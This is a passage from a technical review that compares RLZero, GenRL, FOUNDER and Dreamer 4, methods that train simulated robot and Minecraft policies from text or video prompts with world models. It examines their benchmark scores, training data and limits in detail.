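The mathematical justification is for a slightly different reward, the logarithm of the ratio. Sikchi and colleagues prove that maximising this reward minimises an upper bound on the KL divergence between the states the policy visits and the retrieved ones, if one ignores a term that keeps the policy close to the recordings. Using the logarithm would require training a classifier for each prompt. They tried it and found no benefit, so the shortcut seems harmless in practice.

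#### Results from text prompts

Sikchi's team tested 25 prompts on Walker, Quadruped, Cheetah and Stickman, with five runs each. Most of these prompts, such as "strut like a horse", have no reward function to grade them. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, instead compared a video of each policy with one of a TD3 policy trained on image similarity, and picked the better match for the prompt:

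| | RLZero wins | GenRL wins |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 32 of 35 | 29 of 35 |
| Quadruped | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Cheetah | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Stickman | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 125 (83.2%) | 96 of 125 (76.8%) |

This is good evidence that RLZero matches GenRL in a tiny fraction of the time per prompt, but weak evidence that it produces better behaviour. The gap of 6.4 percentage points would have a standard error of about 5 if the comparisons were independent, and GPT-4o never compared the two methods directly. Replacing the policies' pretraining algorithm made a larger difference, lowering RLZero's win rate on the 19 prompts without Stickman from 84.2% to 71.6%.

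The researchers also measured how closely each policy's states matched the retrieved ones. RLZero averaged 295 and GenRL 246, but this measure favours RLZero because matching those states is its objective. The researchers chose the prompts partly by whether the video component could produce a sensible clip, which helps both methods against the other baselines.

They also tried using InternVideo2's similarity score to judge behaviour, but found that it was often high for behaviour quite unlike the prompt. An algorithm trained on video similarity averaged 0.936 on this score, slightly above RLZero's 0.933, yet won only 44.8% of GPT-4o's comparisons. This supports Wang's explanation for HILP's poor results.

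Sikchi's team tested a version on Walker that skips video generation and uses a small network to translate the prompt's embedding straight into $z$. It did worse than the full method, with a win rate of 65.7% against 91.4%. On "run like a human", it won one comparison, while the full method won five.

#### Results from video prompts

RLZero can also take a video from the user. It then skips the first stage and matches the video's frames to the recordings. Sikchi's team used 17 clips, some from YouTube and some AI-generated, to compare RLZero with SMODICE, an imitation method that trains a new policy for each clip. GPT-4o chose RLZero in 80% of comparisons on Stickman and in all 35 on a three-dimensional humanoid. For the humanoid, RLZero used policies that other researchers had pretrained with human motion-capture data. The test left out GenRL because it had no world model for the humanoid,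 so it does not show whether RLZero or GenRL handles video better.

#### What RLZero gives up

RLZero needs the recordings for every new prompt, whereas data-free GenRL needs none. In these experiments, RLZero also needed joint readings, though the researchers expect that policies trained on images could work without them. The recordings held 5 million steps for most robots and 12 million for Stickman. Random exploration produced few useful Stickman behaviours, so the researchers added 2 million steps from agents trained with true rewards.

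RLZero is also limited to the policies in its pretrained family. It selects a policy once and does not improve it further, whereas GenRL can spend hours improving one behaviour. However, because RLZero does not maximise a reward for each prompt, it avoids the risk of that process exploiting a loophole, as FOUNDER's cosine version did on running.

A wrong video or match still produces the wrong behaviour, although a user can inspect both before running the policy. The video component failed on "kick" for Walker and on raising the hands for Stickman. The image search sometimes matches the background instead of the body, and can confuse Walker's head with its legs because the two look almost the same.

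## How well it works on locomotion and manipulation tasks

Both methods can train a policy for a prompt that was not used in pretraining, but the experiments differ in how much else is new. In the easiest tests, only the sentence is new, because some of the recordings come from an agent that was learning the same task. In the hardest tests, the prompt is a video of a different robot.

| What is new | Example |
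|---|---|
| The prompt | "spider running fast", when the recordings contain running |
| The behaviour, which nobody recorded on purpose | A headstand by Stickman |
| The visual style of a video prompt | A drawn spider as the prompt for Quadruped |
| The camera angle of a video prompt | The kitchen seen from above |
| The body in a video prompt | Walker running, as the prompt for Cheetah |

Each of the five domains has its own world model, trained on recordings of the robot being tested. The Walker and kitchen tasks, for example, use separate models. None of the scores below measures transfer to a new environment.

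### GenRL on behaviours in the recordings

Mazzaglia and colleagues started with 14 tasks for which the dataset includes images from an agent learning exactly that task. They trained ten policies for each. Averaging their scores by type of task gives:

| | GenRL | WM-CLIP | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (3 tasks) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Walking (3 tasks) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Running (4 tasks) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
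| Kitchen (4 tasks) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| All 14 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Stickman lowers the average for running. It scored 0.35, a return of about 307 compared with the expert's 830, while Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah scored between 0.74 and 0.86. WM-CLIP also scored 0.35 on Stickman running, and no other baseline scored above 0.23. As with FOUNDER on this task, the low score is more likely due to the world model or the policy training than to a bad translation of the prompt.

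GenRL's weakest kitchen task was the light switch, where it scored 0.46. TD3 averaged 0.59 on the same task with a reward from SigLIP, which embeds single images. That average has a standard error of 0.16, so GenRL may not really be worse.

### Algorithms without a world model

TD3 was the best of the three model-free algorithms (those without a world model) that Mazzaglia's team tested. The other two, TD3+BC and IQL, stay closer to the recorded actions. TD3+BC penalises actions that differ from them, and IQL imitates them but gives more weight to those that led to higher rewards. All three are trained from scratch for every prompt. With InternVideo2's similarity as the reward, IQL averaged 0.29 and TD3+BC 0.24. Both did slightly better with SigLIP's similarity, with IQL at 0.31 and TD3+BC at 0.33.

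Comparing TD3 with WM-CLIP gives a rough idea of where the gains come from, because both use the similarity between the prompt and what the robot does as their reward:

| | SigLIP (one image) | InternVideo2 (eight frames) |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no world model | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| WM-CLIP, with world model | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The world model alone adds 0.07 and the video embeddings alone add 0.18, but together they add 0.47. GenRL's comparison in latent space adds another 0.10. Most of GenRL's lead over TD3 therefore comes from combining the world model with video embeddings, which WM-CLIP already does. The world model's contribution may not come entirely from practising in imagination, since WM-CLIP's policy also gets a pretrained image encoder, while TD3 must learn its own for each task.

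The same researchers also tried LIV, a vision-language model built to supply rewards for robot control, on the four kitchen tasks. With LIV, the four baselines averaged between 0.02 and 0.20, compared with 0.76 for GenRL. One combination, IQL with LIV, reached 0.53 on the light switch, slightly above GenRL's 0.46. The researchers used LIV's general version because the version fine-tuned for this kitchen was not available. LIV's developers had reported that the general version makes a poor reward without fine-tuning on captioned data from the target domain. The comparison is therefore fair for users who lack such data, but it does not show how well LIV works after fine-tuning.

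Wang and colleagues compared methods on eight Cheetah and kitchen tasks, where FOUNDER averaged 0.84, GenRL 0.49, TD3 0.29 and HILP 0.21. In the kitchen, GenRL beat TD3 on the microwave (1.00 against 0.10) and the kettle (0.35 against 0.03), but TD3 scored slightly higher on the other three kitchen tasks. HILP scored 0 on four of the five kitchen tasks and 0.73 on the sliding cabinet, where GenRL scored 0.62.

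### Behaviours that nobody recorded on purpose

Mazzaglia's team also tested 20 locomotion tasks for which they had trained no data-collecting agent, including headstands, boxing, kneeling and jumping. They plot the individual scores in charts. However, the aligner ablation gives exact averages for each domain over all its tasks, so subtracting the tasks with known scores leaves the average of the others. For Quadruped, six tasks average 0.91 and the three recorded ones scored 0.97, 0.93 and 0.86:

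$$\frac{6 \times 0.91 - (0.97 + 0.93 + 0.86)}{3} = 0.90$$

The same calculation for every robot gives these averages, which are accurate to about 0.01:

| | GenRL, recorded on purpose | GenRL, other behaviours | WM-CLIP, other behaviours | TD3, other behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | 0.92 | 0.90 (3 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Cheetah | 0.74 | 1.03 (2 tasks) | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Walker | 0.93 | 0.66 (6 tasks) | 0.63 | 0.47 |
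| Stickman | 0.63 | 0.67 (9 tasks) | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.74 (20 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.40 |

GenRL's scores drop surprisingly little from the ten recorded behaviours to the 20 others, but the two groups are not equally hard. Fourteen of the 20 are positions to hold, such as lying down or standing on one foot, whereas seven of the ten recorded behaviours involve walking or running. Cheetah scores 0.74 for running and 1.03 for its other tasks, which are only standing upright and lying down. Walker offers a closer comparison because its six other tasks include a flip and a high kick as well as poses. Its average falls from 0.93 on the recorded tasks to 0.66 on those six.

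These behaviours may also occur in the recordings by accident. Each locomotion dataset contains roughly a million images from an exploration agent, and a robot that tries out random movements will spend a lot of time lying on the ground. Mazzaglia and colleagues attribute the results to this varied data. The test therefore shows that GenRL can find and reproduce useful behaviour in data that nobody organised by task. That is valuable in practice, but the test doesn't show that GenRL can produce movements unlike any in the data.

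IQL and TD3+BC tended to do worse than the less conservative methods on these tasks. The researchers suggest that imitating parts of the recordings rarely produces high reward when no recording shows the complete task. That would be an argument for training the policy in imagination, where it can combine movements from different recordings.

All of these scores depend on a reward function for grading, which is hard to write for many behaviours a person might request. GenRL's anonymised project page, *Multimodal foundation world models*, shows decoded targets for prompts like "doing the moonwalk" and "doing a cartwheel", neither of which is among the scored tasks. Sikchi and colleagues note that the obvious test for such prompts is to ask people how closely the behaviour matches what they expected. The average scores exclude these prompts, so they may overstate how well GenRL handles prompts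 that users word freely.

### FOUNDER on 19 text prompts

Wang and colleagues tested standing, walking, running and flipping on every body for which the task was available, plus five kitchen tasks. They trained six policies per task with FOUNDER and reran GenRL under the same conditions. The first column of scores comes from GenRL's own paper, for the 14 tasks on which it gives exact numbers:

| Task | GenRL, own paper | GenRL, rerun | FOUNDER |
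|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stand | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Walker walk | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Walker run | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Cheetah run | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Quadruped stand | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Quadruped walk | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped run | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Stickman stand | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Stickman walk | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Stickman run | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
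| Kitchen microwave | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen light | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen burner | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen slide | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| **Average of these 14** | **0.80** | **0.67** | **0.87** |
| Cheetah stand | – | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Cheetah flip | – | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| Walker flip | – | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Stickman flip | – | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Kitchen kettle | – | 0.35 | 0.33 |
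| **Average of all 19** | – | **0.60** | **0.81** |

FOUNDER's lead of 0.21 over the GenRL rerun is large, but half of it comes from two tasks, the Cheetah flip and the light switch. Without them, FOUNDER averages 0.79 and GenRL 0.68. The two methods are about equal at walking, running and flipping on Walker. FOUNDER's advantage is more consistent on Stickman and Quadruped, where it scored higher on all seven tasks.

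FOUNDER scores 0.97 on the Cheetah flip, while GenRL scores −0.04. This is one of FOUNDER's most impressive results because the Cheetah recordings come only from an agent learning to run and an exploration agent.

For the last five tasks in the table, the recordings include no agent that was learning the task. FOUNDER averages 0.64 on these five and 0.87 on the other 14, while the rerun of GenRL averages 0.40 and 0.67. Both drops are much larger than the one for GenRL's 20 extra tasks, probably because three of the five tasks are flips and only one is a pose.

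In the kitchen, FOUNDER scored 0.97 or more on three tasks but only 0.60 on the burner and 0.33 on the kettle. The burner is the only kitchen task where the temporal-distance reward clearly hurt, since the version of FOUNDER with a cosine reward succeeded every time. The mapping function must therefore have produced a usable goal state from "the burner becomes red". Every method compared did poorly on the kettle, where GenRL had the best score at only 0.35. The recordings may contain too few examples of a moving kettle.

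The burner score has a large reported standard deviation, 0.49, but this adds little information because any list of successes and failures with a mean of 0.60 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.49$. Readers cannot tell from it whether some trained policies always worked and others never did, or whether most of them worked about half the time. The difference matters to someone who plans to train one policy and use it.

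### Three estimates for the same 14 tasks

On the 14 shared tasks, FOUNDER leads GenRL by 0.20 using the scores from the rerun and by 0.07 using the scores GenRL's developers reported. Wang's team changed three things that might explain the difference.

The first is the wording of the prompts, which they revised only for FOUNDER, on eight of the 14 tasks. If better wording explained FOUNDER's lead, the lead should be largest on those eight tasks. It is actually larger on the other six:

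| | GenRL, own paper | GenRL, rerun | FOUNDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt (6 tasks) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Revised prompt (8 tasks) | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The six tasks with unchanged prompts include all four kitchen tasks, so this comparison mixes the effects of wording and task type. Wording may still matter for some tasks. For example, the score for Stickman standing rose from 0.60 to 0.91 when the method changed from GenRL to FOUNDER and the prompt changed from "standing" to "standing like a human".

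The second is the new set of Quadruped recordings. GenRL's average on the three Quadruped tasks fell from 0.92 to 0.80, which accounts for a fifth of its total decline. FOUNDER averaged 0.94 on the same tasks, so the recordings were evidently good enough for that method. GenRL's walking and running scores also varied much more than FOUNDER's, with standard deviations of about 0.2 compared with 0.05 or less.

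Finally, the rerun used six training runs per task instead of ten. This matters most in the kitchen, which accounts for three fifths of the decline even though its recordings and prompts were the same as in the original paper. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the decline. Mazzaglia's ten runs on the sliding cabinet all succeeded, averaging 1.00 with a standard error of zero. If the true success rate were 0.62, as in the rerun, all ten would succeed less than 1% of the time. Some other difference in the set-up probably contributed, but neither paper identifies one.

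The rerun is the more controlled comparison because both methods learned from the same recordings. The original scores are a useful check, since researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method. FOUNDER's average is still higher than the original one, and it scores higher on nine of the 14 tasks and lower on four. But half of the remaining lead comes from the light switch task, and without it FOUNDER averages 0.87 against 0.83.

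### Video prompts in another style

A video prompt avoids the modality gap, but it may still look nothing like the robot's own recordings. Mazzaglia and colleagues gave GenRL short clips of people in action, generated with Meta's AI tool, and decoded the targets into videos that show Stickman making the same movements. In *Multimodal foundation world models*, they also use six tasks, including a high kick for Stickman and walking for Quadruped, to show that GenRL can learn behaviours from a video.

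Wang's team scored both methods on five clips from GenRL's code repository. These scores are shown here next to the methods' scores for text prompts on the same tasks. The team describes the clips as real-world videos, though the file name of the spider clip suggests it is a drawing.

| Task | Video prompt | GenRL, video | FOUNDER, video | GenRL, text | FOUNDER, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah stand | Person standing up with raised hands | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
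| Quadruped walk | Drawn spider | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah run | Running dog | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Stickman walk | Walking man | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Kitchen microwave | Microwave being opened | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Both methods still work well when the video style changes. Their average scores are less than 0.1 below those with text prompts, even though the policy's only information about the task is eight frames of a dog or a drawing. FOUNDER has the higher average, but GenRL scores higher on two of the five tasks and ties on another. FOUNDER's lead of 0.07 here doesn't suggest that it handles unfamiliar videos better, because it led by about 0.09 with text prompts.

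GenRL scores higher with video prompts than with text prompts on Cheetah standing, and FOUNDER does on Quadruped walking, although Wang and colleagues treat the text scores as upper bounds for the video scores. A video can apparently specify a task better than a sentence can, perhaps because it shows a posture or style that the sentence doesn't describe.

### Another body or camera angle

FOUNDER's clearest advantage is on simulator videos that show a different robot from the one being trained. Wang's team took clips of Cheetah, Walker and Stickman running and flipping, and used each as a prompt for the other two robots. This gave 12 tests, each with a single eight-frame video and four training runs. FOUNDER had the best score in 11 of the 12 tests.

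The tests vary in difficulty. Four of them pair Walker with Stickman, which have similar bodies. The other eight involve Cheetah, which resembles neither. When Cheetah had to copy Walker or Stickman, FOUNDER succeeded and every baseline failed completely.

Half of those failures would have been expected anyway, because GenRL could not make Cheetah flip from a text prompt either. Its failure to learn the flip from a video of Walker is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing bodies. The running results are more informative, because GenRL scored 0.68 on Cheetah running with text and 0.63 with the dog, but could not learn to run from Walker or Stickman.

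In the camera tests, the robot's camera stayed in its pretraining position and only the prompt showed the task from a different angle. The researchers ran five of these tests in locomotion and four in the kitchen, where they filmed two tasks from both the right and above. FOUNDER matched or beat the baselines on most of them. It was the only method to learn a successful policy for Cheetah running, Walker walking and the burner task filmed from the right. GenRL was the worst baseline in the kitchen. Wang's team present both sets of tests in charts, so the size of these differences is less certain than their direction.

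### Does GenRL only match appearances?

From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that GenRL works much like style transfer, redrawing a video in the simulator's visual style, and that FOUNDER instead recovers the physical state behind the video. GenRL's single-frame states and similarity reward make this interpretation plausible.

Several scores fit this explanation. GenRL could copy a dog filmed from the side, which looks rather like Cheetah, but not the upright Walker. Its best result on the real-world clips was for Cheetah standing. That task is to hold an upright shape, which a method that matched only appearance could do well. GenRL did much worse than FOUNDER at learning to walk from the clip of the man.

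The claim is too strong if taken literally, though. A policy that copied only the appearance of running would stay roughly in place, as the cosine version of FOUNDER does. GenRL scores 0.63 from the dog video, which requires real forward movement and is slightly higher than FOUNDER's 0.60.

The tests with other bodies also favour FOUNDER for a separate reason. They cover only running and flipping, where temporal distance gives FOUNDER a large advantage even when the prompt is text. Its better reward could therefore produce much of the lead even if both methods interpreted the video equally well. Tests on standing, where FOUNDER depends less on its reward, would help to show whether the lead comes from the reward or from better interpretation of the video.

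GenRL might also fail because the connector receives an unfamiliar embedding. Both methods start from the same InternVideo2 embedding, so FOUNDER has no extra information about the video. But GenRL's connector was trained only on clips of one robot, filmed by one camera, and GenRL's scores collapsed when the connector received text embeddings without the aligner. A clip of Walker or of the kitchen from above could cause a similar failure. The embedding of a Walker clip, for example, might combine "upright" with "running", and the closest match among Cheetah's recorded movements could be rearing up on its hind legs.

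Decoding GenRL's target would help check this. If Walker's video decodes to a running Cheetah, the problem is in the reward or the policy training. If it decodes to Cheetah rearing up, the translation failed, and passing the video through the aligner first, as GenRL does with text, might help. Neither paper reports results for this.

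## What the training data and the world model cannot supply

GenRL's world models learned from data collected by two kinds of agent. Plan2Explore agents had no task and looked for situations where several predictors disagreed about what would happen next, which usually means that the model has seen little of those situations. DreamerV3 agents collected the rest while learning particular tasks, such as running. Mazzaglia and colleagues kept these agents' replay buffers, the stores of past experience from which they learn, so the running data should contain early falls as well as fast strides.

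| Domain | Images from exploration | Images from agents learning a task | Tasks | Share from task agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1.0M | 1.5M | Stand, walk, run | 60% |
| Stickman | 1.0M | 1.5M | Stand, walk, run | 60% |
| Quadruped | 1.0M | 1.5M | Stand, walk, run | 60% |
| Cheetah | 0.8M | 1.0M | Run | 55% |
| Kitchen | 0.8M | 2.8M | Microwave, light, burner, sliding cabinet | 78% |

Nearly two thirds of the 12.9 million images come from agents that were learning a task. The Cheetah counts are uncertain because Wang and colleagues, who reused the same recordings, list the two numbers the other way round, with 820,000 images from the running agent and a million from exploration.

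### What "without rewards" covers

The DreamerV3 agents that helped produce the data were trained with true reward functions for 14 tasks, ten in locomotion and four in the kitchen. Anyone who has trained an agent to run this way already has a running policy and doesn't need GenRL to make another. GenRL's scores on those 14 tasks show that it can use a sentence to pick out a behaviour from a large unlabelled collection, but not that a robot can learn to run when nobody has ever written a reward for running.

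GenRL reduces the number of reward functions needed by learning behaviours for which nobody had trained an agent. It averaged 0.74 on 20 such locomotion behaviours, so ten reward functions supported 30 behaviours. There was no saving in the kitchen, where four reward functions supported four scored tasks.

Deleting the reward labels doesn't remove the rewards' effect on what was recorded. An agent rewarded for running spends more and more of its time running, so a world model trained on half a million of its images gets many examples of strides to predict. The reward functions therefore helped determine which movements the world model simulates well. GenRL needs no reward for a new prompt, but the published versions needed rewards to obtain good data.

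Mazzaglia's team suggest a small set of demonstrations as an alternative source of training data. Someone would then have to operate the robot instead of writing reward functions. The claim to work without rewards would be strongest where robots already do useful work and record it, though these recordings might contain few failures and little exploration.

### Training on parts of the Walker data

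To find out which recordings matter, Mazzaglia and colleagues trained separate models on different parts of the Walker dataset and tested each on all the Walker tasks, with ten runs per task. They used data-free policy learning, so the policies had no access to the recordings left out of pretraining.

The complete dataset gave the best results, followed by the exploration data alone. Among the task recordings, those from the running agent were more useful across tasks than those from the walking or standing agents. The standing data varied least and supported only simple tasks, such as lying down and sitting on the knees.

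Exploration data came second, which is the best available evidence that GenRL can work without rewards, because no task reward had shaped that data. However, the exploration set has a million images, twice as many as each task set, so its advantage over the running data could come partly from size. Cutting the exploration set to 500,000 images would have separated the two effects. The experiment also covers only Walker, and locomotion is where exploration should work best.

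The advantage of the running data over the standing data probably comes from greater variety. An agent that is learning to run has to get up, balance and take slow steps before it can run fast, and its replay buffer contains all of these stages. An agent that is learning to stand may soon succeed, and its images are nearly identical from then on. Its early attempts would still show the robot on the ground, which may be why the standing data were enough for lying down.

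Mazzaglia's team acknowledge that more complex tasks require some expert data or demonstrations of the behaviour. They consider this partly inevitable because an agent that learns from data must observe complex behaviour before it can reproduce it. Wang's team write that the offline data limits how well FOUNDER can perform.

The recordings do not have to include deliberate demonstrations of the whole behaviour. FOUNDER scored 0.97 on the Cheetah flip, although no agent in that dataset was learning to flip. A world model predicts one step at a time, so a policy can join short pieces of movement from different recordings into a sequence that no recording contains. But the recordings do have to contain those pieces, or something similar. When they are missing, the world model's prediction is a guess, and more practice in imagination will not correct it.

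### Why the kitchen is harder than locomotion

Exploration supplies those pieces far more easily for a walking robot than for a robot arm. Every motor command changes the pose of a Walker or a Stickman, so an agent that tries many commands will pass through many poses, including some useful for kneeling or lying down. A cabinet door moves only if the arm reaches the handle, grips it and pulls in the right direction.

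If undirected movement got each of these three steps right one time in 50, it would open the door once in $50^3 = 125{,}000$ attempts. Plan2Explore does better because it seeks out unfamiliar states, but an arm can take up many unfamiliar positions without touching anything. An agent that has never moved a door also has little evidence that doors are worth exploring.

Mazzaglia and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to add kitchen tasks to their benchmark. GenRL could retrieve the four tasks in the recordings and usually manage similar ones, such as reaching the microwave, but the researchers admit that none of the extra behaviours would be particularly useful.

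When they asked for something more useful, opening the double-door cabinet at the top left, the arm sometimes reached for the cabinet but did not open it. They explain that the recordings probably never show that cabinet open. If so, the method lacks two things it needs:

- **A target.** The connector learned to produce latent states that occurred in the recordings, and in all of those the cabinet is closed. The closest state to the prompt may be one with the arm beside a closed door.
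- **A simulation.** Even with a correct target, the world model has no examples of what happens when the arm pulls that handle, so the policy cannot practise the movement.

A better reward or a better video-language model would solve neither problem. The researchers point out that the baselines would have the same trouble because they learn from the same recordings. This is also why GenRL's kitchen scores cover only tasks that an agent had already learned with a reward. Its good results on new behaviours all come from locomotion.

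### Reconstruction and the blurred Minecraft targets

The second limit comes from how the world model learns its latent states. Without a reward predictor, the model learns to keep details in those states mainly because the decoder must reconstruct the image from them. A detail's effect on the reconstruction error depends largely on how many pixels it covers, which may have little to do with how much it matters for the task.

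DreamerV3 uses 64 × 64 images for Minecraft. In an image that size, a distant zombie three pixels wide and six tall covers 18 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%, so the model could reduce its error more by drawing the grass slightly better than by drawing the zombie. In an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, the reward predictor partly compensates, because rewards for hitting a zombie are harder to predict from a latent state that omits it, but GenRL has no such correction.

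Mazzaglia's team trained GenRL on about four million Minecraft images that a DreamerV3 agent had collected, then decoded the targets for several text prompts. Even with a small model, the decoded images showed the right type of landscape, but they were much blurrier than in the other domains. A larger model added some detail but did not fix the blur. The team expects such targets to be good enough for "navigate to a beach" but perhaps not for "attack a zombie". They report no task scores for Minecraft.

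The paper attributes the blur in its decoded Minecraft prompts to the difficulty of reconstructing complex images. The connector may also contribute. The word "forest" fits many different views, and a compromise between their latent states would decode to a blurred picture. Decoding the latent states of real Minecraft images would help separate the two explanations. If those pictures were sharp, the connector would be the main problem. The published pictures show only decoded prompts.

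The policy trains on latent states rather than decoded images, so the blur is a symptom and doesn't harm the policy directly. The harm comes if the zombie is also missing from the latent state, because two imagined situations that differ only in whether a zombie is present then get the same reward.

### FOUNDER in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues chose five Minecraft tasks from MineDojo, a benchmark with thousands of tasks written in ordinary language. They used its prompts unchanged: "hunt a cow", "shear a sheep", "chop trees to obtain log", "obtain milk from a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The researchers gave the agent 128 × 128 images and simplified its controls. They trained three policies per task and measured how often each succeeded.

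FOUNDER did better than GenRL on three tasks and about equally well on two. On those three, its average success rate was above GenRL's 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but an interval from three runs is only a rough estimate.

The other comparison was with MineCLIP, a video-language model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of Minecraft material from the internet. Its reward for a clip is

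$$r = \max\Big(P_G - \frac{1}{N_T},\, 0\Big),$$

where $P_G$ is the probability that the clip matches the prompt rather than one of the other prompts on a list, and $N_T$ is the number of prompts on the list. The fraction $1/N_T$ is the probability of guessing correctly. With 20 prompts, a clip with $P_G = 0.65$ earns 0.60, and a clip with $P_G = 0.04$ earns nothing. Wang's team used these rewards to train a policy with the model-free algorithm IQL.

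FOUNDER matched or beat this baseline on three of the five tasks. The researchers call the baseline an oracle because MineCLIP had the advantage of specialised training. The label fits the baseline's reward better than its policy, which was trained with IQL. IQL was one of the weaker algorithms in GenRL's own tests, where it averaged 0.29 over the 14 locomotion and kitchen tasks with InternVideo2's rewards. The result shows that a general video-language model plus a world model can compete with a specialised reward plus IQL, but not that FOUNDER's reward is as good as MineCLIP's. Testing that would require training a policy with each reward in the same world model.

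The Minecraft data again came largely from agents with a task:

| Source of the recordings | Images |
|---|---|
| Agent learning to hunt cows | 1.0M |
| Agent learning to chop trees | 0.81M |
| Agent learning to shear sheep | 0.61M |
| Plan2Explore | 1.0M |

About 70% of the images come from agents that were learning three of the five test tasks. No agent was learning the other two, milking cows and hunting sheep, but the recordings probably contain the parts of both. The agent learning to hunt cows approached and attacked them, and the agent learning to shear sheep approached them and used a tool on them. The two tasks are therefore a fair test of whether FOUNDER can recombine recorded behaviour, but not of whether it can learn a task from exploration data alone.

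FOUNDER may outperform GenRL because it needs less detail in the target, since it needs only one usable goal state and GenRL needs eight. Its lead doesn't come from avoiding reconstruction, because its world model also learns by reconstructing images. The higher resolution can't explain the lead either if both methods used the same images, as the set-up suggests.

### Eight frames and long tasks

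InternVideo2 processes eight frames at a time. Minecraft runs at 20 frames per second, and FOUNDER's agent acts on every frame, so a clip of eight consecutive frames lasts 0.4 seconds. A clip that short can show an axe hitting a tree, but not someone collecting wood, making a pickaxe from it and digging for stone. The embedding of a sentence about all three steps therefore has no counterpart among the clips used to train the connector or the mapping function.

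The eight-frame limit applies to the target, and a policy can take much longer to reach it. For example, FOUNDER's goal state for an open microwave doesn't specify how long the arm may take to get there. But the distance predictor has a limit too, because its predictions are capped at the maximum label, which is given to states from different trajectories. The predicted distance to a goal several stages away may therefore stay the same whatever the agent does, leaving the policy without guidance until it happens to get closer.

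GenRL's connector produces a target sequence of eight states, which would be too short for a task with several stages.

Both teams leave long tasks to future work and propose similar solutions. Mazzaglia and colleagues would train several short behaviours and have another model, such as a large language model, combine them. Wang and colleagues would use a foundation model to divide the task into steps and give the agent a better long-term memory. Neither proposal removes the need for data on each step. An agent that cannot open the cabinet will fail at "open the cabinet and take out a cup", however well a language model divides the instruction.

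### Dreamer 4

Newer world models have overcome much of the difficulty with Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a two-billion-parameter system that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its tokenizer compresses each video frame into a set of continuous vectors, and its transformer predicts the next frame's vectors by starting from random noise and removing it in four steps.

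To test how well the model simulates the game, a human player tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model, including building a wall, riding a boat and fighting monsters. The player completed 14. In Oasis, the best earlier model in the comparison, the player completed only five, partly because Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had never built.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only stored data. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. Training the policy in imagination worked better than copying the human players, by a larger margin on harder milestones.

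Dreamer 4 simulates Minecraft in detail even though its tokenizer trains by reconstructing images, partly with a loss that compares visual features as well as individual pixels. GenRL's blurred targets therefore probably have less to do with reconstruction itself than with GenRL's small recurrent model, low-resolution images and way of predicting frames. Dreamer 4 needs far more hardware, though. Hafner's team used between 256 and 1,024 specialised processors for training, while GenRL's pretraining takes five days on one graphics card.

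Dreamer 4 could also ease the shortage of data. GenRL and FOUNDER need training data that records the action accompanying every image, which rules out ordinary video. Hafner's team trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only part of it. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is a model trained with all of them, the predictions of the version given 100 hours of actions scored 85% on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. With ten hours of actions, they scored 53% and 75%.

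They then supplied actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, and tested the model in two quite different-looking regions that appeared in its training data only as video without actions. It still reached 76% and 80%. If this carried over to robots, a model might learn how cabinet doors move from videos of other people's kitchens, and how the robot's arm moves from a smaller set of recordings. No experiment has yet shown this for a robot arm that has never opened a door.

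Dreamer 4 takes its rewards from labelled recordings of human play rather than from prompts. The recordings include a log of events, such as obtaining an item, which the researchers used to label 20 tasks with rewards. A reward predictor learned from these labels. The agent received each task as a number on a list, and the researchers supplied the sequence of tasks that leads to diamonds. They note that text embeddings could easily replace the numbers, and they leave language understanding to future work. Text embeddings would change only how the user names a task, and the reward predictor would still need labelled examples.

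*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4 that covers 200 tasks and feeds CLIP embeddings of their instructions to the reward predictor and to a policy that imitates the recordings. The embeddings identify the task for these two networks, but the reward still comes from a trained predictor. The world model's predictions don't depend on language.

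### World models without reconstruction

Other researchers have removed the decoder, so they need another way to stop the encoder from giving every image the same code. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that discourages different parts of the latent state from carrying the same information. Its agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 on standard robot-control tasks and trained 1.59 times faster. It did substantially better when the objects that mattered were tiny, which is the result most relevant to a light switch or a distant zombie.

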